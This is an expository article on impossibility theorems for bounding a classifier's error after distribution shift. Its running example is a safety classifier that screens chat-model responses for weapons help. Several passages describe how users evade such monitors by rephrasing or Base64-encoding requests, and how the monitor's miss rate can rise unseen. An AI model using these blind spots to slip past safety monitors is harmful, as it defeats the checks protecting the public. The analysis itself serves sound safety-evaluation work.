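# Impossibility theorems for bounding a classifier's error under unrestricted domain shift

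## Training data, deployment data and the classical error bound

A classifier is a function that assigns a label, such as "spam" or "not spam", to an input. Developers usually fit one to labelled examples and then measure its error on other labelled examples that they held out. Statistical learning theory explains why this measured error predicts later performance well if later inputs come from the same probability distribution as the test examples. A change in the distribution is called domain shift or distribution shift, and domain adaptation is the study of how to learn across such a change. Since 2006, researchers in this field have proved upper bounds on a classifier's error after a shift. Since 2010, they have also proved impossibility theorems, which show that no method can give a useful bound without some assumption about how the old and new distributions are related.

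The running example is a company that runs a chat model and wants to keep it from helping anyone build a weapon. A second, smaller model reads each prompt together with the response and outputs 1 for dangerous or 0 for harmless. Reviewers labelled several thousand of these pairs in spring, and the classifier was wrong on 4% of the 2,000 they held out for testing. By autumn, the users have changed, some of them have found new ways to phrase forbidden requests, and the chat model has been updated. The company wants to know how often the classifier is wrong now, but nobody has labelled any autumn traffic.

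Real systems fit this description fairly closely. Anthropic runs classifiers on live conversations with its Claude models, and their output can add instructions to the model's prompt or, in a narrow set of cases, stop a response. One classifier detects queries about nuclear weapons. Its developers could not test it on users' conversations or classified material, so they generated hundreds of synthetic cases. On these, Anthropic reports a detection rate of 94.8%, no false positives and 96.2% correct labels overall. These figures imply that about 73% of the test cases were weapons queries, a much larger share than ordinary traffic could plausibly contain. The 3.8% error rate therefore applies to an unusual mixture of inputs.

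A shift can greatly reduce a classifier's performance. In *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026), a report on a competition entry, a safety classifier built on the multilingual language model XLM-RoBERTa scored 0.834 on validation data and 0.448 on the shifted test set. Leong (2026) points out in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* that a drop in accuracy from 95% to 80% produces no error signal until true labels arrive, which may take days or weeks in production.

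### Sources, targets and labelling rules

The source distribution, S, is the one the labelled data came from, which here is spring pairs with the reviewers' labels. The target distribution, T, is the one the classifier is used on, which here is autumn pairs with the labels that reviewers would give them. For a classifier h, the source error ErrS(h) is the probability that h mislabels an example drawn from S, and the target error ErrT(h) is the same probability for T. The company knows that ErrS(h) is close to 0.04 and wants to know ErrT(h).

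Each distribution consists of an input distribution, which determines how often each kind of conversation occurs, and a labelling rule, which gives the probability of each label given the input. If three in ten reviewers would call a certain answer about fertiliser dangerous, the labelling rule gives label 1 a probability of 0.3 for that answer.

Covariate shift is the assumption that the distribution of inputs changes but the labelling rule stays fixed. It holds if autumn brings more chemistry students but reviewers would still label each question as they did in spring. It fails if the company rewrites its safety policy in July and reviewers then label a text dangerous that they would have labelled harmless before. Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, says the assumption is reasonable for some tasks, such as part-of-speech tagging, but may fail for others.

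Coverage is the extent to which inputs that occur in the target also occur in the source. If 3% of autumn users encode their requests in Base64, a scheme that turns text into strings of letters and digits, and no spring user did, coverage is incomplete. Coverage is full when the target's support, the set of inputs that can occur there, lies inside the source's. Even then, some inputs may be much rarer in the source than in the target. The density ratio measures how many times as likely an input is under the target as under the source, so an input five times as common in autumn as in spring has a ratio of 5. B denotes the largest value of this ratio. Ben-David works with the inverse, 1/B, and calls it the weight ratio.

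### Classifiers that disagree

The remaining definitions depend on the hypothesis class H, the set of classifiers the developer is prepared to consider. Suppose a neural network gives every pair a safety score between 0 and 1, with low scores meaning danger, and the company can choose only a cutoff t, flagging pairs that score below t. Then H is the set of all such threshold rules. A larger class might include a classifier for every setting of the network's weights.

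Two classifiers h and g in H disagree on some inputs. Write DisS(h, g) for the probability of a disagreement on a source input and DisT(h, g) for the probability on a target input. The discrepancy is the largest gap between the two over all pairs of classifiers in the class:

d = max over h, g in H of | DisS(h, g) − DisT(h, g) |

For instance, cutoffs of 0.3 and 0.5 disagree on exactly the pairs scoring from 0.3 up to 0.5. If 10% of spring pairs and 25% of autumn pairs fall in that band, the gap is 0.15, and d is also 0.15 unless another band has a larger gap. *Domain Adaptation* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2009) introduced the name and this form. Other papers use a divergence twice as large and halve it in their theorems. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) notes that the two conventions agree for classification.

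Discrepancy compares inputs and ignores labels. Labels enter through the joint error, λ (lambda), the smallest sum of source error and target error that a single classifier in H achieves:

λ = min over h in H of [ ErrS(h) + ErrT(h) ]

If a cutoff of 0.4 errs on 3% of spring pairs and 5% of autumn pairs, and no other cutoff has a lower total, then λ is 0.08. A small joint error means that at least one rule in the class has low error in both seasons, even if the company chose a different one.

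### Learning, bounding and estimating

The literature on domain shift covers three tasks with similar names, and a theorem about one may not apply to the others.

The learner's goal is to produce a good classifier for the target, and success is usually judged relative to the best classifier available. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, count a learner as successful if, with high probability, its target error is at most a small margin above that of the best classifier in H. For example, if the best available cutoff misclassifies 30% of autumn traffic, a learner that misclassifies 31% has succeeded.

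An upper bound on a fixed classifier's target error is a number that the error does not exceed. It must be computable from data the company could have, and it must hold, with a stated confidence, for every pair of source and target that the assumptions allow. A bound of 1 is always correct but useless, because no error rate can exceed 1.

An estimate of the target error should be close to the true value but may fall above or below it. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, estimate the error rate of safety classifiers much like the one in the example. They train small probes on a classifier's internal state to predict the probability that each verdict is wrong, then average these probabilities to estimate the error rate without labels. The estimate is sound when the probes are calibrated to current traffic, which is itself a condition on the target domain. Their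 probe-based alarm can miss a loss of accuracy that leaves the monitored statistics unchanged.

*Learning Bounds for Domain Adaptation*, by Blitzer, Crammer and colleagues, uses a simple example to show that learning a good target classifier is a different problem from bounding the error of a fixed one. The target labels are the exact opposite of the source labels, as if the company's database had begun in July to record dangerous as 0 and harmless as 1. A learner that knew about the switch could reverse every prediction and do as well as before. But if the distribution of inputs has stayed the same, the fixed spring classifier, which had a source error of 4%, is now wrong 96% of the time.

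A safety argument is a structured case, with evidence and stated assumptions, that a system's risk in use is below a given level. It needs a bound on the error of the particular classifier the company will run. The company gains little from knowing that a better classifier could be found, and the true error could be higher than an estimate with no guaranteed margin. Sandoval and Topcu also state their safety claim as a bound, namely that agreement with the deployer's policy stays above a committed floor.

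### The bound in four lines

*Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2006) introduced the first version of the classical bound, which assumes that both distributions share a labelling rule. The following year, Blitzer and colleagues corrected the distance in the bound so that it ranged over pairs of classifiers. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives the version now in general use, which allows the labelling rule to differ between the distributions.

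The proof rests on the triangle inequality for classification error. Let h be the company's classifier and h* the classifier in H that attains the joint error. Whenever h mislabels an input, either h* mislabels it as well or the two disagree. And whenever two classifiers disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong. Hence:

1. ErrT(h) ≤ ErrT(h*) + DisT(h, h*), by the triangle inequality on the target.
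2. DisT(h, h*) ≤ DisS(h, h*) + d, by the definition of discrepancy.
3. DisS(h, h*) ≤ ErrS(h) + ErrS(h*), by the triangle inequality on the source.
4. ErrT(h) ≤ ErrS(h) + d + λ, on putting these together, since ErrS(h*) + ErrT(h*) = λ.

The target error is at most the source error plus the discrepancy plus the joint error. With the figures used so far, the bound is 0.04 + 0.15 + 0.08 = 0.27, so the classifier errs on no more than 27% of autumn traffic. The derivation does not assume covariate shift or coverage, and the bound holds for every classifier in H, however the developer obtained it.

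The upper bound can also be very loose. In 2006 Ben-David and colleagues tested the theory on a part-of-speech tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal* and applied to biomedical abstracts. With the original features, the two kinds of text were almost perfectly separable, with an approximate distance of 1.796 out of a maximum of 2. The tagger's error on the abstracts was 0.253, which is poor but far below what the bound allows at that distance.

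### Which terms can the company measure?

Source error is easy to estimate. With 2,000 held-out spring pairs and an observed error of 4%, the usual 95% confidence interval extends less than one percentage point either way.

Discrepancy requires only inputs, and the company has plenty of those from both seasons. How many it needs depends on the VC dimension of H, the largest number of points that classifiers in H can label in every possible way. For thresholds on a line the dimension is 1: a single point can get either label, but of two points the lower one can never get 0 while the higher gets 1. In their 2010 journal paper Ben-David and colleagues replace d by its value in two unlabelled samples of size m and add a term for sampling error,

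4 √( (2v log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m ),

where v is the VC dimension and δ the probability that the bound fails. For thresholds, with 100,000 pairs from each season and δ at 0.05, the term is 0.067. A linear classifier on 1,600 word features has a VC dimension of 1,601, and there the same samples give a term of 2.5, which makes the bound worthless. To bring it down to 0.1 the company would need about 100 million pairs from each season. A large provider may well have them, but the formula is hardly practical for a small one, let alone for neural networks with far higher dimensions.

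The distance is also hard to compute. The usual shortcut is to train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs and estimate the distance from its accuracy. Since training may miss the best separator, this gives a lower estimate of the distance, but the theorem requires an upper one, which is intractable to find for linear classifiers in general. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge this and use the shortcut only for illustration. In a safety argument, underestimating the distance could make the error bound too low and the classifier seem safer than it is. *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2024) gave the first provably efficient tests for a localised version of the distance, in which one of the two classifiers is held fixed.

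The joint error λ, by contrast, cannot be estimated from either kind of data. Spring labels can only show that λ is large, since it is never smaller than the lowest source error in the class. Showing that it is small would also require autumn labels, because λ includes the error on autumn data. More unlabelled traffic does not help. Ben-David and colleagues observe that a developer with enough labelled target data to estimate λ would not need to adapt a source classifier.

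In their own experiments on product reviews, they treated λ as negligible because words of praise and blame mean much the same in a review of a novel as in a review of a deep fryer, so one good classifier for both probably exists. That argument is sensible for reviews, but it rests on knowledge of the subject from outside the data. Somebody would have to make a similar argument for weapons queries, where some users have a motive to find phrasings on which the old rule fails.

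Most later bounds also include a term that cannot be estimated without target labels. Mansour and colleagues replace λ with the target error of the best target classifier plus the disagreement between the best source and target classifiers. This can give a tighter bound, but it still depends on target labels. In their survey, Redko and colleagues mark a term that cannot be estimated in most of the bounds they tabulate. The classical bound has nevertheless remained a starting point. *Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* (2026) builds on it, but also gives examples in which matched inputs do not lead to good performance on the target.

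### Twelve points on a line

An example from the impossibility paper of Ben-David and colleagues shows how much the joint error can matter. Twelve evenly spaced points on a line alternate between target and source, starting with a target point. Each distribution is uniform over its own six points. Every source point has label 0 and every target point has label 1. H is the class of thresholds, which assign label 1 to points below t and label 0 to the rest.

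Two thresholds disagree on the stretch of line between them. Because the points alternate, any stretch contains as many source points as target points, give or take one. Each point carries a probability of 1/6, so the discrepancy is 1/6. For the joint error it is enough to move the threshold from left to right and count mistakes:

| Position of the threshold | Source error | Target error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
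| Below all points | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Just above the first target point | 0 | 5/6 | 5/6 |
| Just above the first source point | 1/6 | 5/6 | 1 |
| Just above the last target point | 5/6 | 0 | 5/6 |
| Above all points | 1 | 0 | 1 |

At the positions in between, the sums alternate between 5/6 and 1, so the joint error is 5/6. (Ben-David and colleagues give the two quantities only up to constants, as ξ and 1 − ξ for points a distance ξ apart.) A developer who sees the six source labels may well choose the classifier that outputs 0 everywhere, because its source error is zero. The bound on its target error is 0 + 1/6 + 5/6 = 1, and the classifier gets every target point wrong.

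Adding points makes the source and target inputs look more alike but does not lower the bound. With n points of each kind, the discrepancy is 1/n and the joint error is 1 − 1/n, so at n = 100 the discrepancy is only 0.01 and the bound is still 1. Covariate shift holds for every n because no point belongs to both distributions, so a single labelling rule that gives 1 at the target points and 0 at the source points fits both. The source distribution covers none of the target points, although giving each one a tiny source probability would make coverage formally complete and change almost nothing else.

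A richer hypothesis class does not lower the bound either. If H contains every possible function on the twelve points, some classifier labels all of them correctly, so the joint error drops to 0. But two classifiers in H can disagree on all the target points and none of the source points, which raises the discrepancy to 1, so the bound is again 1.

If the six target points have label 0 instead, and the class is thresholds, the joint error becomes 0, the bound becomes 1/6, and the classifier that answers 0 everywhere makes no mistakes. But the developer, who has source labels and unlabelled target points, sees the same data as before.

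## The view that no bound exists without labels from deployment

The developer in the twelve-point example cannot tell whether the target labels are all 1 or all 0. According to one view, every developer without target labels is in the same position. Unlabelled traffic shows which inputs occur in deployment but not how reviewers would label them, so any bound on the target error depends on an assumption about the missing labels. This view rests mainly on two theorems in the 2010 impossibility paper by Ben-David and colleagues. For a classifier already in use, the same argument gives an exact range for its target error.

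### Two theorems about every learner

The theorems concern a learner, meaning any procedure that takes m labelled examples from the source and n unlabelled inputs from the target and returns a classifier. It may carry out any computation, use random numbers and return a classifier from outside the hypothesis class H. Ben-David and colleagues ask which assumptions would suffice for such a learner to succeed. To succeed, a single learner must come within any chosen margin of the best classifier in H, with any chosen confidence, and the sample sizes it needs must be the same for every source and target that satisfy the assumptions.

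By the classical bound, a small discrepancy d and a small joint error λ are together sufficient for a small target error. A learner that minimises its error on a large source sample has a source error of about λ or less, and hence a target error of about d + 2λ or less. Each theorem replaces one of these two assumptions with covariate shift.

- Covariate shift and a small joint error do not suffice. Suppose that, on some part of the input space, the sets of inputs to which classifiers in H give label 1 are nested inside one another, and that there are more than two such sets. Then for every ε > 0 there are a source distribution and a distribution of target inputs such that, for every learner and all sample sizes m and n, some labelling rule satisfies covariate shift, keeps λ at or below ε, and gives the learner a target error of at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2.
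- Covariate shift and a small discrepancy do not suffice. Suppose that the VC dimension of H is much smaller than the number of possible inputs, as it is for any class of finite VC dimension on an infinite input space. Then for every ε > 0 there are a source distribution and a distribution of target inputs with d at or below ε such that, for every learner and all sample sizes m and n, some labelling rule satisfies covariate shift and gives the learner a target error of at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2.

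Write L for the labelled source sample, U for the unlabelled target sample and A(L, U) for the classifier that the learner A returns. The conclusion is the same in both theorems:

Pr[ ErrT(A(L, U)) ≥ 1/2 ] ≥ 1/2.

Threshold rules meet both conditions on H, because the sets of points below each cutoff are nested and their VC dimension is 1. A classifier with an error of 1/2 on a yes-or-no question does no better than a coin toss.

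### Proof for a small discrepancy

The proof uses the alternating points on a line, now with k points of each kind, and the class of thresholds.

1. Let the source be uniform over its k points, all with label 0, and let the target inputs be uniform over the other k points. The discrepancy is 1/k, so choosing k of at least 1/ε brings it down to ε.
2. Consider two labelling rules. The all-1 rule gives label 1 to every target point and the all-0 rule gives label 0 to every target point. Both give label 0 to the source points. Since no point belongs to both distributions, either rule satisfies covariate shift.
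3. The labelled sample contains only source points, on which the rules agree, and the target sample contains no labels. The data therefore have the same distribution under both rules, and so does the classifier that the learner returns.
4. Take any classifier h that the learner might return. At each target point h answers either 0 or 1, so it is wrong under exactly one of the two rules. Averaged over the target points, its error under the all-1 rule and its error under the all-0 rule add up to exactly 1.
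5. At least one of these errors is therefore 1/2 or more, whatever samples the learner received. Let p be the probability of an error of at least 1/2 under the all-1 rule, and q the same probability under the all-0 rule. Every possible pair of samples counts towards p or q or both, so p + q ≥ 1, and at least one of p and q is 1/2 or more. The corresponding rule is the one on which the learner fails.

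The failure occurs even though the hypothesis class H contains a classifier with zero target error under either rule, since the thresholds include one that answers 1 everywhere and one that answers 0 everywhere. No proof can raise the figure of 1/2 for these two rules, because with an even k, a learner can put its cutoff in the middle of the line and be wrong on exactly half of the target points under either rule.

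The two rules differ in their joint error λ, which is 0 under the all-0 rule and 1 − 1/k under the all-1 rule. A developer who somehow knew that λ was small could discard the all-1 rule and use the classifier that answers 0 everywhere. The theorem shows that no algorithm can make up for not knowing λ, which explains why the term has remained in bounds up to the recent one by Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*.

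### Proof for a small joint error

A simple version of the proof uses the company's safety scores. Suppose that in spring, reviewers called every pair scoring below 0.2 dangerous and every pair scoring 0.6 or above harmless, and no pair scored in between. In autumn, every pair scores from 0.2 up to 0.6. Cutoffs of 0.2 and 0.6 both fit all the spring labels.

The cutoff of 0.6 makes no mistakes in either season if all the autumn pairs are dangerous, and the cutoff of 0.2 makes none if they are all harmless, so the joint error is 0 in both cases. The company's data are also the same in both cases, and any classifier's two possible target errors again add up to 1, so the rest of the argument still applies. The company can be certain that some cutoff is right in both seasons and still be unable to find out which one.

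The problem is the discrepancy, which is at its maximum of 1 because the cutoffs 0.2 and 0.6 agree on every spring pair and disagree on every autumn pair. The proof needs only two classifiers that agree on one input and disagree on another, and three nested sets always provide them.

Ben-David and colleagues use a more complex construction in which the target is less clearly separated from the source. The source inputs are spread over the interval from 0 to 1, and the target inputs all lie in the last stretch, of length ε. A few source points, all labeled 1, also lie in this stretch, alternating with the target points. The target points are either all labeled 1 or all labeled 0, and λ is at most 2ε in both cases. A learner that copied the nearest source label would predict 1 on every target point, so it would always be wrong if the target labels were 0.

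Together with the classical bound, the theorems show that assuming covariate shift adds little. A learner can succeed without the assumption when d and λ are both small, and the assumption is not enough for success when either is large. Ben-David and colleagues call it "in a sense irrelevant" here. That judgement holds for covariate shift without any condition on coverage, which is the form the theorems use.

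### The order of the quantifiers

Both theorems fix the source distribution and the distribution of target inputs before the learner and the sample sizes are chosen. Every learner therefore fails on the same two distributions at every sample size, and labelling another ten million spring pairs would not help. Only the labelling rule depends on the learner and the sample sizes, and it is always one of the same two candidates.

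This order also limits the conclusion, because no single labelling makes every learner fail. A learner that always answers 0 makes no errors under the all-0 rule, and one that always answers 1 makes none under the all-1 rule. The company's autumn classifier may well be excellent, but the theorems rule out proving this from spring labels and unlabelled autumn traffic alone.

Unlike many lower bounds in learning theory, these do not weaken as the sample grows, because they come from missing information rather than a shortage of examples. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, draws the same distinction for economics and the other empirical sciences. Statistical theory deals with the limits of a finite sample, while identification problems persist however large the sample is, and Manski regards them as often the dominant difficulty.

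*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) supports this view for classifiers that return a set of plausible labels and must include the true one at a stated rate, say 90%, within every class. The proof constructs two targets that place a certain class in different regions of the input space but produce identical data, even with unlimited labelled source data and unlimited unlabelled target inputs. A rule that uses no target labels and meets the 90% requirement on both targets must return needlessly large sets on one of them. A rule that returned every label would always include the true one, but it would be uninformative, like an error bound of 1.

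### Overlapping support

In both proofs, the source and target have no inputs in common. This may seem contrived, since real spring and autumn traffic overlap a great deal. A common stronger version of the covariate shift assumption therefore also requires full coverage, but as Ben-David and colleagues note, a tiny source probability at each target point satisfies this requirement.

Suppose the target's points together receive a source probability of 0.000001, one in a million. Support now overlaps completely, and covariate shift requires the source labels at these points to match the target's. But 10,000 independent draws from the source miss all of these points with probability

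(1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.99.

When this happens, the data again look the same under the all-1 rule and the all-0 rule. The two failure probabilities then add up to at least 0.99 instead of 1, so under one of the rules the learner has a target error of at least 1/2 with probability at least 0.495. The source technically covers every target point, but if it spreads the tiny probability evenly over those points, each is a million times as likely in the target as in the source, and the density-ratio bound B is 1,000,000.

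The order of the quantifiers is different here, because the bad distribution depends on the sample size, whereas in the original theorems a single one works for all sample sizes. If the mass stays at one in a million, a large enough source sample will include some of the target's points, and 10 million draws would miss them all with a probability of only about 0.00005. For the construction to work against 10 million labels, the mass must be lowered to one in a billion. This makes little practical difference to a safety argument, because a company that knows only that the supports overlap, and not by how much, cannot say how many labels would be enough.

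A few hits may not be enough. If the source gives the target's points a total probability of one in a million, 10 million draws would land on them about ten times. If the target has 1,000 equally likely points whose labels are unrelated, about 990 of them remain unlabelled. Ben-David and colleagues point out that in realistic problems the set of possible inputs is far larger than any sample, so the same input is unlikely to appear in both the source and target samples. Any pattern of labels on the two samples is then consistent with covariate shift. Conversations with a chat model are an extreme case, because two long ones almost never match word for word. For such data, the covariate shift assumption has little content without some claim about how similar inputs share labels.

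Later work quantifies the overlap by capping the density ratio, which excludes the one-in-a-million construction. However, Redko and colleagues list a 2012 hardness result by Ben-David and Urner that holds even with such a cap. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) study an operator who wants to certify that a system answers at least a given share of target traffic and that at most a given share of those answers are wrong. They assume covariate shift and a known cap on the ratio. They prove that if the ratio itself is unknown, no certification procedure succeeds uniformly over all such shifts, whatever the sample sizes. Their counterexample sets both shares at one half. They recover a guarantee by assuming that the shift follows strata specified in advance.

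### The range of error for a classifier already in use

A learner can at least choose a classifier that is wrong half the time under every candidate rule, but the company cannot, because it has already chosen its classifier h.

Assume for the moment that the labelling rule is fixed wherever the source covers the target, and that data are unlimited. Let τ (tau) be the fraction of target traffic that the source does not cover, and let e be the probability that a target input is covered and h mislabels it. The company can work out e. Spring labels show how often h errs on each kind of covered input, and autumn traffic shows how common each kind has become. Errors on the uncovered part can add anything from 0, if h happens to be right on all of it, to τ, if h is wrong on all of it. Hence

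e ≤ ErrT(h) ≤ e + τ.

Suppose that 5% of autumn traffic consists of encoded requests and other kinds of input that never occurred in spring, and that errors on the remaining inputs amount to 1% of all autumn traffic. The classifier's error rate on autumn traffic is then between 1% and 6%. Every value in this range is possible, because some labelling of the new kinds of input produces it without changing anything the company can observe.

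A valid upper bound must allow for the top of the interval even when the true error is at the bottom. Suppose a method computes a bound from the company's data and is correct with 95% confidence for every possible labelling. If h is wrong on all the uncovered traffic, the true error is 6%, so any such method must return at least 6% in at least 95% of cases. But the data have the same distribution when h is right on all the uncovered traffic, so the method still returns at least 6% in at least 95% of cases, even though the true error is then only 1%.

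Economists have long used this interval, usually where the missing labels are missing survey answers, and they call its ends worst-case bounds. If 1% of the people in a survey say yes and 5% do not reply, the share who would say yes is between 1% and 6%. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) traces the derivation to a 1989 paper by Manski. The bounds are sharp, meaning that any other valid region computed from the same data must contain the whole interval. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) shows this for a version whose width is also proportional to the missing share. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) points out that identification is not all or nothing. A company that can show its error is at most 6% knows a good deal, even if it cannot determine the exact rate.

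The machine-learning literature has reached the same conclusion. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives a short proof that no learner with source data alone can guarantee a low error on both of two targets whose labels are opposite on an uncovered region. Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2016), in *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation*, give an upper bound on target error with a separate term for the uncovered region, equal to the region's probability multiplied by the worst error that any classifier in H could have there. They cannot evaluate that worst error without target labels, but the term cannot exceed τ.

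A company that instead reports a single error rate of about 1.05% in its safety argument would be assuming that the classifier does equally well on covered and uncovered traffic. Manski calls this kind of step "wishful extrapolation". He also objects more generally to choosing one hypothesis among several that fit the data because it is simpler, since nobody has given a serious reason to think simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. The objection is strong here, since people may encode their requests precisely because the classifier handles encoded text badly.

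Even when the interval for the overall error is narrow, the interval for the miss rate, the share of dangerous requests that the classifier fails to catch, can also be very wide. Suppose that dangerous requests of familiar kinds make up 0.1% of autumn traffic, and that the classifier catches 95% of them but passes all the uncovered traffic as harmless. If the uncovered traffic contains nothing dangerous, the miss rate is 5%. If all of it is dangerous, dangerous requests make up 5.1% of traffic and the classifier misses about 98% of them (5.005 of the 5.1 percentage points). The overall error still lies between 1% and 6%, but the miss rate could be anything from 5% to 98%. Since the classifier's purpose is to catch rare requests, a safety argument has to address the miss rate, and even a small gap in coverage can make the interval for it too wide to be useful.

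This assumes that the labelling rule stays fixed on the covered inputs. If the rule can also change there, as it did when the database swapped its 0s and 1s, the spring labels don't constrain any autumn label. The interval then runs from 0 to 1, even when spring and autumn inputs have the same distribution, and the only upper bound on the error that holds for every labelling is 1.

### Identifying the error and identifying the labelling rule

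*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) shows that estimating a classifier's error is in general no easier than bounding it or finding the correct labels, even though a company could know how many mistakes its classifier makes without knowing which answers are wrong. The paper assumes that the developer knows the source distribution and the distribution of target inputs exactly. Proposition 1 states that, without further assumptions, the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is identifiable if and only if the target labelling rule is.

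Anyone who knows the labelling rule and the distribution of inputs can calculate the error of any classifier. To prove the converse, suppose that two labelling rules, r and r′, both fit everything the developer knows but differ on some inputs that occur in the target. Construct a classifier that answers 0 wherever r gives label 1 a higher probability than r′ does, and 1 wherever r gives it a lower probability. On every input where the rules differ, this classifier is more likely to be wrong under r than under r′. Its error is therefore higher under r, and the developer cannot tell which error is correct.

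The proposition covers all classifiers at once, and a particular classifier may be an exception. Suppose the company knows from police statistics that 2% of autumn requests are dangerous. It then knows that a classifier that calls every request harmless has an error of 2%, even without knowing which requests are dangerous. Such exceptions require outside knowledge that fits the particular classifier.

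Their Corollary 1 is that, without assumptions about the classifier, no method of estimating accuracy from unlabelled data works for every kind of shift. A method that is correct under one assumption about the shift can be wrong under another, even when both assumptions are reasonable and fit the data perfectly.

To illustrate this, Garg and colleagues compare covariate shift with label shift, another common assumption. Under label shift, the proportions of the classes change while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same, as in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026). This would hold if dangerous requests became rarer in autumn but requests in each class were worded as they were in spring. Unlike under covariate shift, the labelling rule would then change, because an ambiguous text is less likely to be dangerous when dangerous texts are rarer.

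Their example has one numerical input and two bell curves; the numbers used here are added. Suppose that the scores of dangerous spring texts are normally distributed around 4 and those of harmless ones around 6, both with standard deviation 1, and that the spring test set contains equal numbers of each. In autumn, the distribution of scores changes to exactly what one would get by combining 10% of the dangerous curve with 90% of the harmless curve.

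Either label shift or covariate shift could explain this. Under label shift, 10% of all autumn texts are dangerous, as are 10% of those with a score of 5. Under covariate shift, half of the autumn texts with a score of 5 are dangerous, the same share as in spring.

| Classifier | Target error under covariate shift | Target error under label shift |
|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 28% | 10% |
| Flags scores below 4 | 22% | 7% |
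| Flags scores below 5 | 16% | 16% |

Either assumption alone is enough to calculate the new error rate. Under covariate shift, the company weights each spring error by how much more or less common its score has become. Under label shift, it weights errors on dangerous texts by 0.2 and errors on harmless texts by 1.8, because dangerous texts have fallen from 50% to 10% of the total and harmless texts have risen from 50% to 90%. For the classifier that flags scores below 4, one calculation gives an error rate of 22% and the other gives 7%, and even unlimited unlabelled data would not show which is right.

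The last row shows that when the source classes are equal in size, a cutoff midway between the curves has the same error on each class, so the two calculations agree. This is a small correction to Garg and colleagues, who write that the two errors differ for every classifier. Their conclusion still holds, because a single classifier with two possible errors is enough to disprove any claim that a method works in all cases.

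### What the theorems leave open

These results show that failure after a shift is compatible with the data, not that it is likely. They assign no probabilities to the possible labellings. Ben-David and colleagues say that adaptation works in practice, for animals and people as well as machines, and infer that real sources and targets must be related in some way that the theory has yet to capture. Han and colleagues also say that methods without target labels need not fail on every shift. Garg and colleagues propose their own estimator but acknowledge that it must give wrong answers on some shifts. The proofs do not address whether a safety argument may treat the labellings on which a classifier fails as too improbable to matter.

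The results also apply only to learners with no labelled target examples, a restriction Ben-David and colleagues state explicitly. In both proofs, a single correct target label would decide between the all-1 rule and the all-0 rule. Real traffic has far more than two possible labellings, so one label would rule out much less, but a random sample of labelled autumn pairs would give a direct estimate of the autumn error without any assumption about spring. The learner in the theorems must also answer every input, so the theorems do not cover a system that may decline to answer.

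A developer who has no target labels can still bound the classifier's error by adopting an assumption that excludes the labelling that would make it high. This assumption is difficult to justify because, when two labelling rules fit the available data equally well, those data cannot support excluding one and not the other. The justification has to come from another source, such as knowledge of the subject or experience with earlier shifts.

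Unlabelled data can sometimes refute an assumption. If a third cluster of autumn scores appeared around 9, no combination of the two spring curves could produce it, so label shift would be false. But a good fit does not prove label shift. The scores in the example above fit it perfectly, and covariate shift might still be true. Covariate shift is harder to refute because it constrains only how labels depend on inputs, so it is compatible with any distribution of autumn inputs.

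According to Ben-David and colleagues, a good assumption should be mathematically precise, strong enough to yield a guarantee, and something a subject expert could judge, at least roughly, for the task at hand. For example, a person who knows how weapons queries are phrased should be able to say whether and how far the assumption holds. In 2010, it seemed to them that very few of the assumptions in use met all of these requirements.

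## The view that a fixed labelling rule and good coverage are enough

Covariate shift alone gives no bound on the target error, but covariate shift with a known cap on the density ratio does. Many statisticians and machine-learning researchers think this pair of assumptions describes deployment well. In their view, the right label depends on something stable about the input, while the mix of inputs drifts with time, place and customers. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) gives the example of X-rays, where doctors are likely to reach the same diagnosis for the same patient from images taken on two similar machines. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) mentions hospitals whose patients differ in age and background although the same symptoms point to the same disease. For the company, the claim would be that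 reviewers in autumn judge a chemistry question as they did in spring, and that nearly everything autumn users type had some counterpart in spring.

In *Improving Predictive Inference under Covariate Shift by Weighting the Log-Likelihood Function*, Shimodaira (2000) introduced the standard remedy, which is to weight each source example by its density ratio during training. The weights matter when the model cannot represent the true labelling rule. For example, if the model is a straight line and the true rule is a curve, the line that best fits spring inputs is usually not the one that best fits autumn inputs. Sugiyama and colleagues extended the method to choosing between models, and found ways to estimate the ratio from two sets of unlabelled inputs without estimating either distribution.

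### A bound that needs no target data

Write S(x) and T(x) for the probability of input x under the source and the target, w(x) for the density ratio T(x)/S(x), and e(x) for the probability that h mislabels x. Covariate shift makes e(x) the same in both seasons, so

ErrT(h) = Σ T(x) e(x) = Σ w(x) S(x) e(x) ≤ B × Σ S(x) e(x) = B × ErrS(h).

The target error is at most B times the source error. Ben-David points out that the bound requires no unlabelled target data if B is known. It also holds for every classifier, so it does not depend on the hypothesis class, its VC dimension or the joint error λ.

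Suppose that a classifier makes no mistakes on 100,000 labelled spring pairs. If its source error were p, the probability of this would be (1 − p)^100,000, which is below 5% when p exceeds 0.003%. So with 95% confidence, the source error is at most 0.003%, and if B is 50, the target error is at most 0.15%. Making no mistakes on 2,000 labelled autumn pairs would give the same bound on target error, so 50 spring labels are needed here to match one autumn label.

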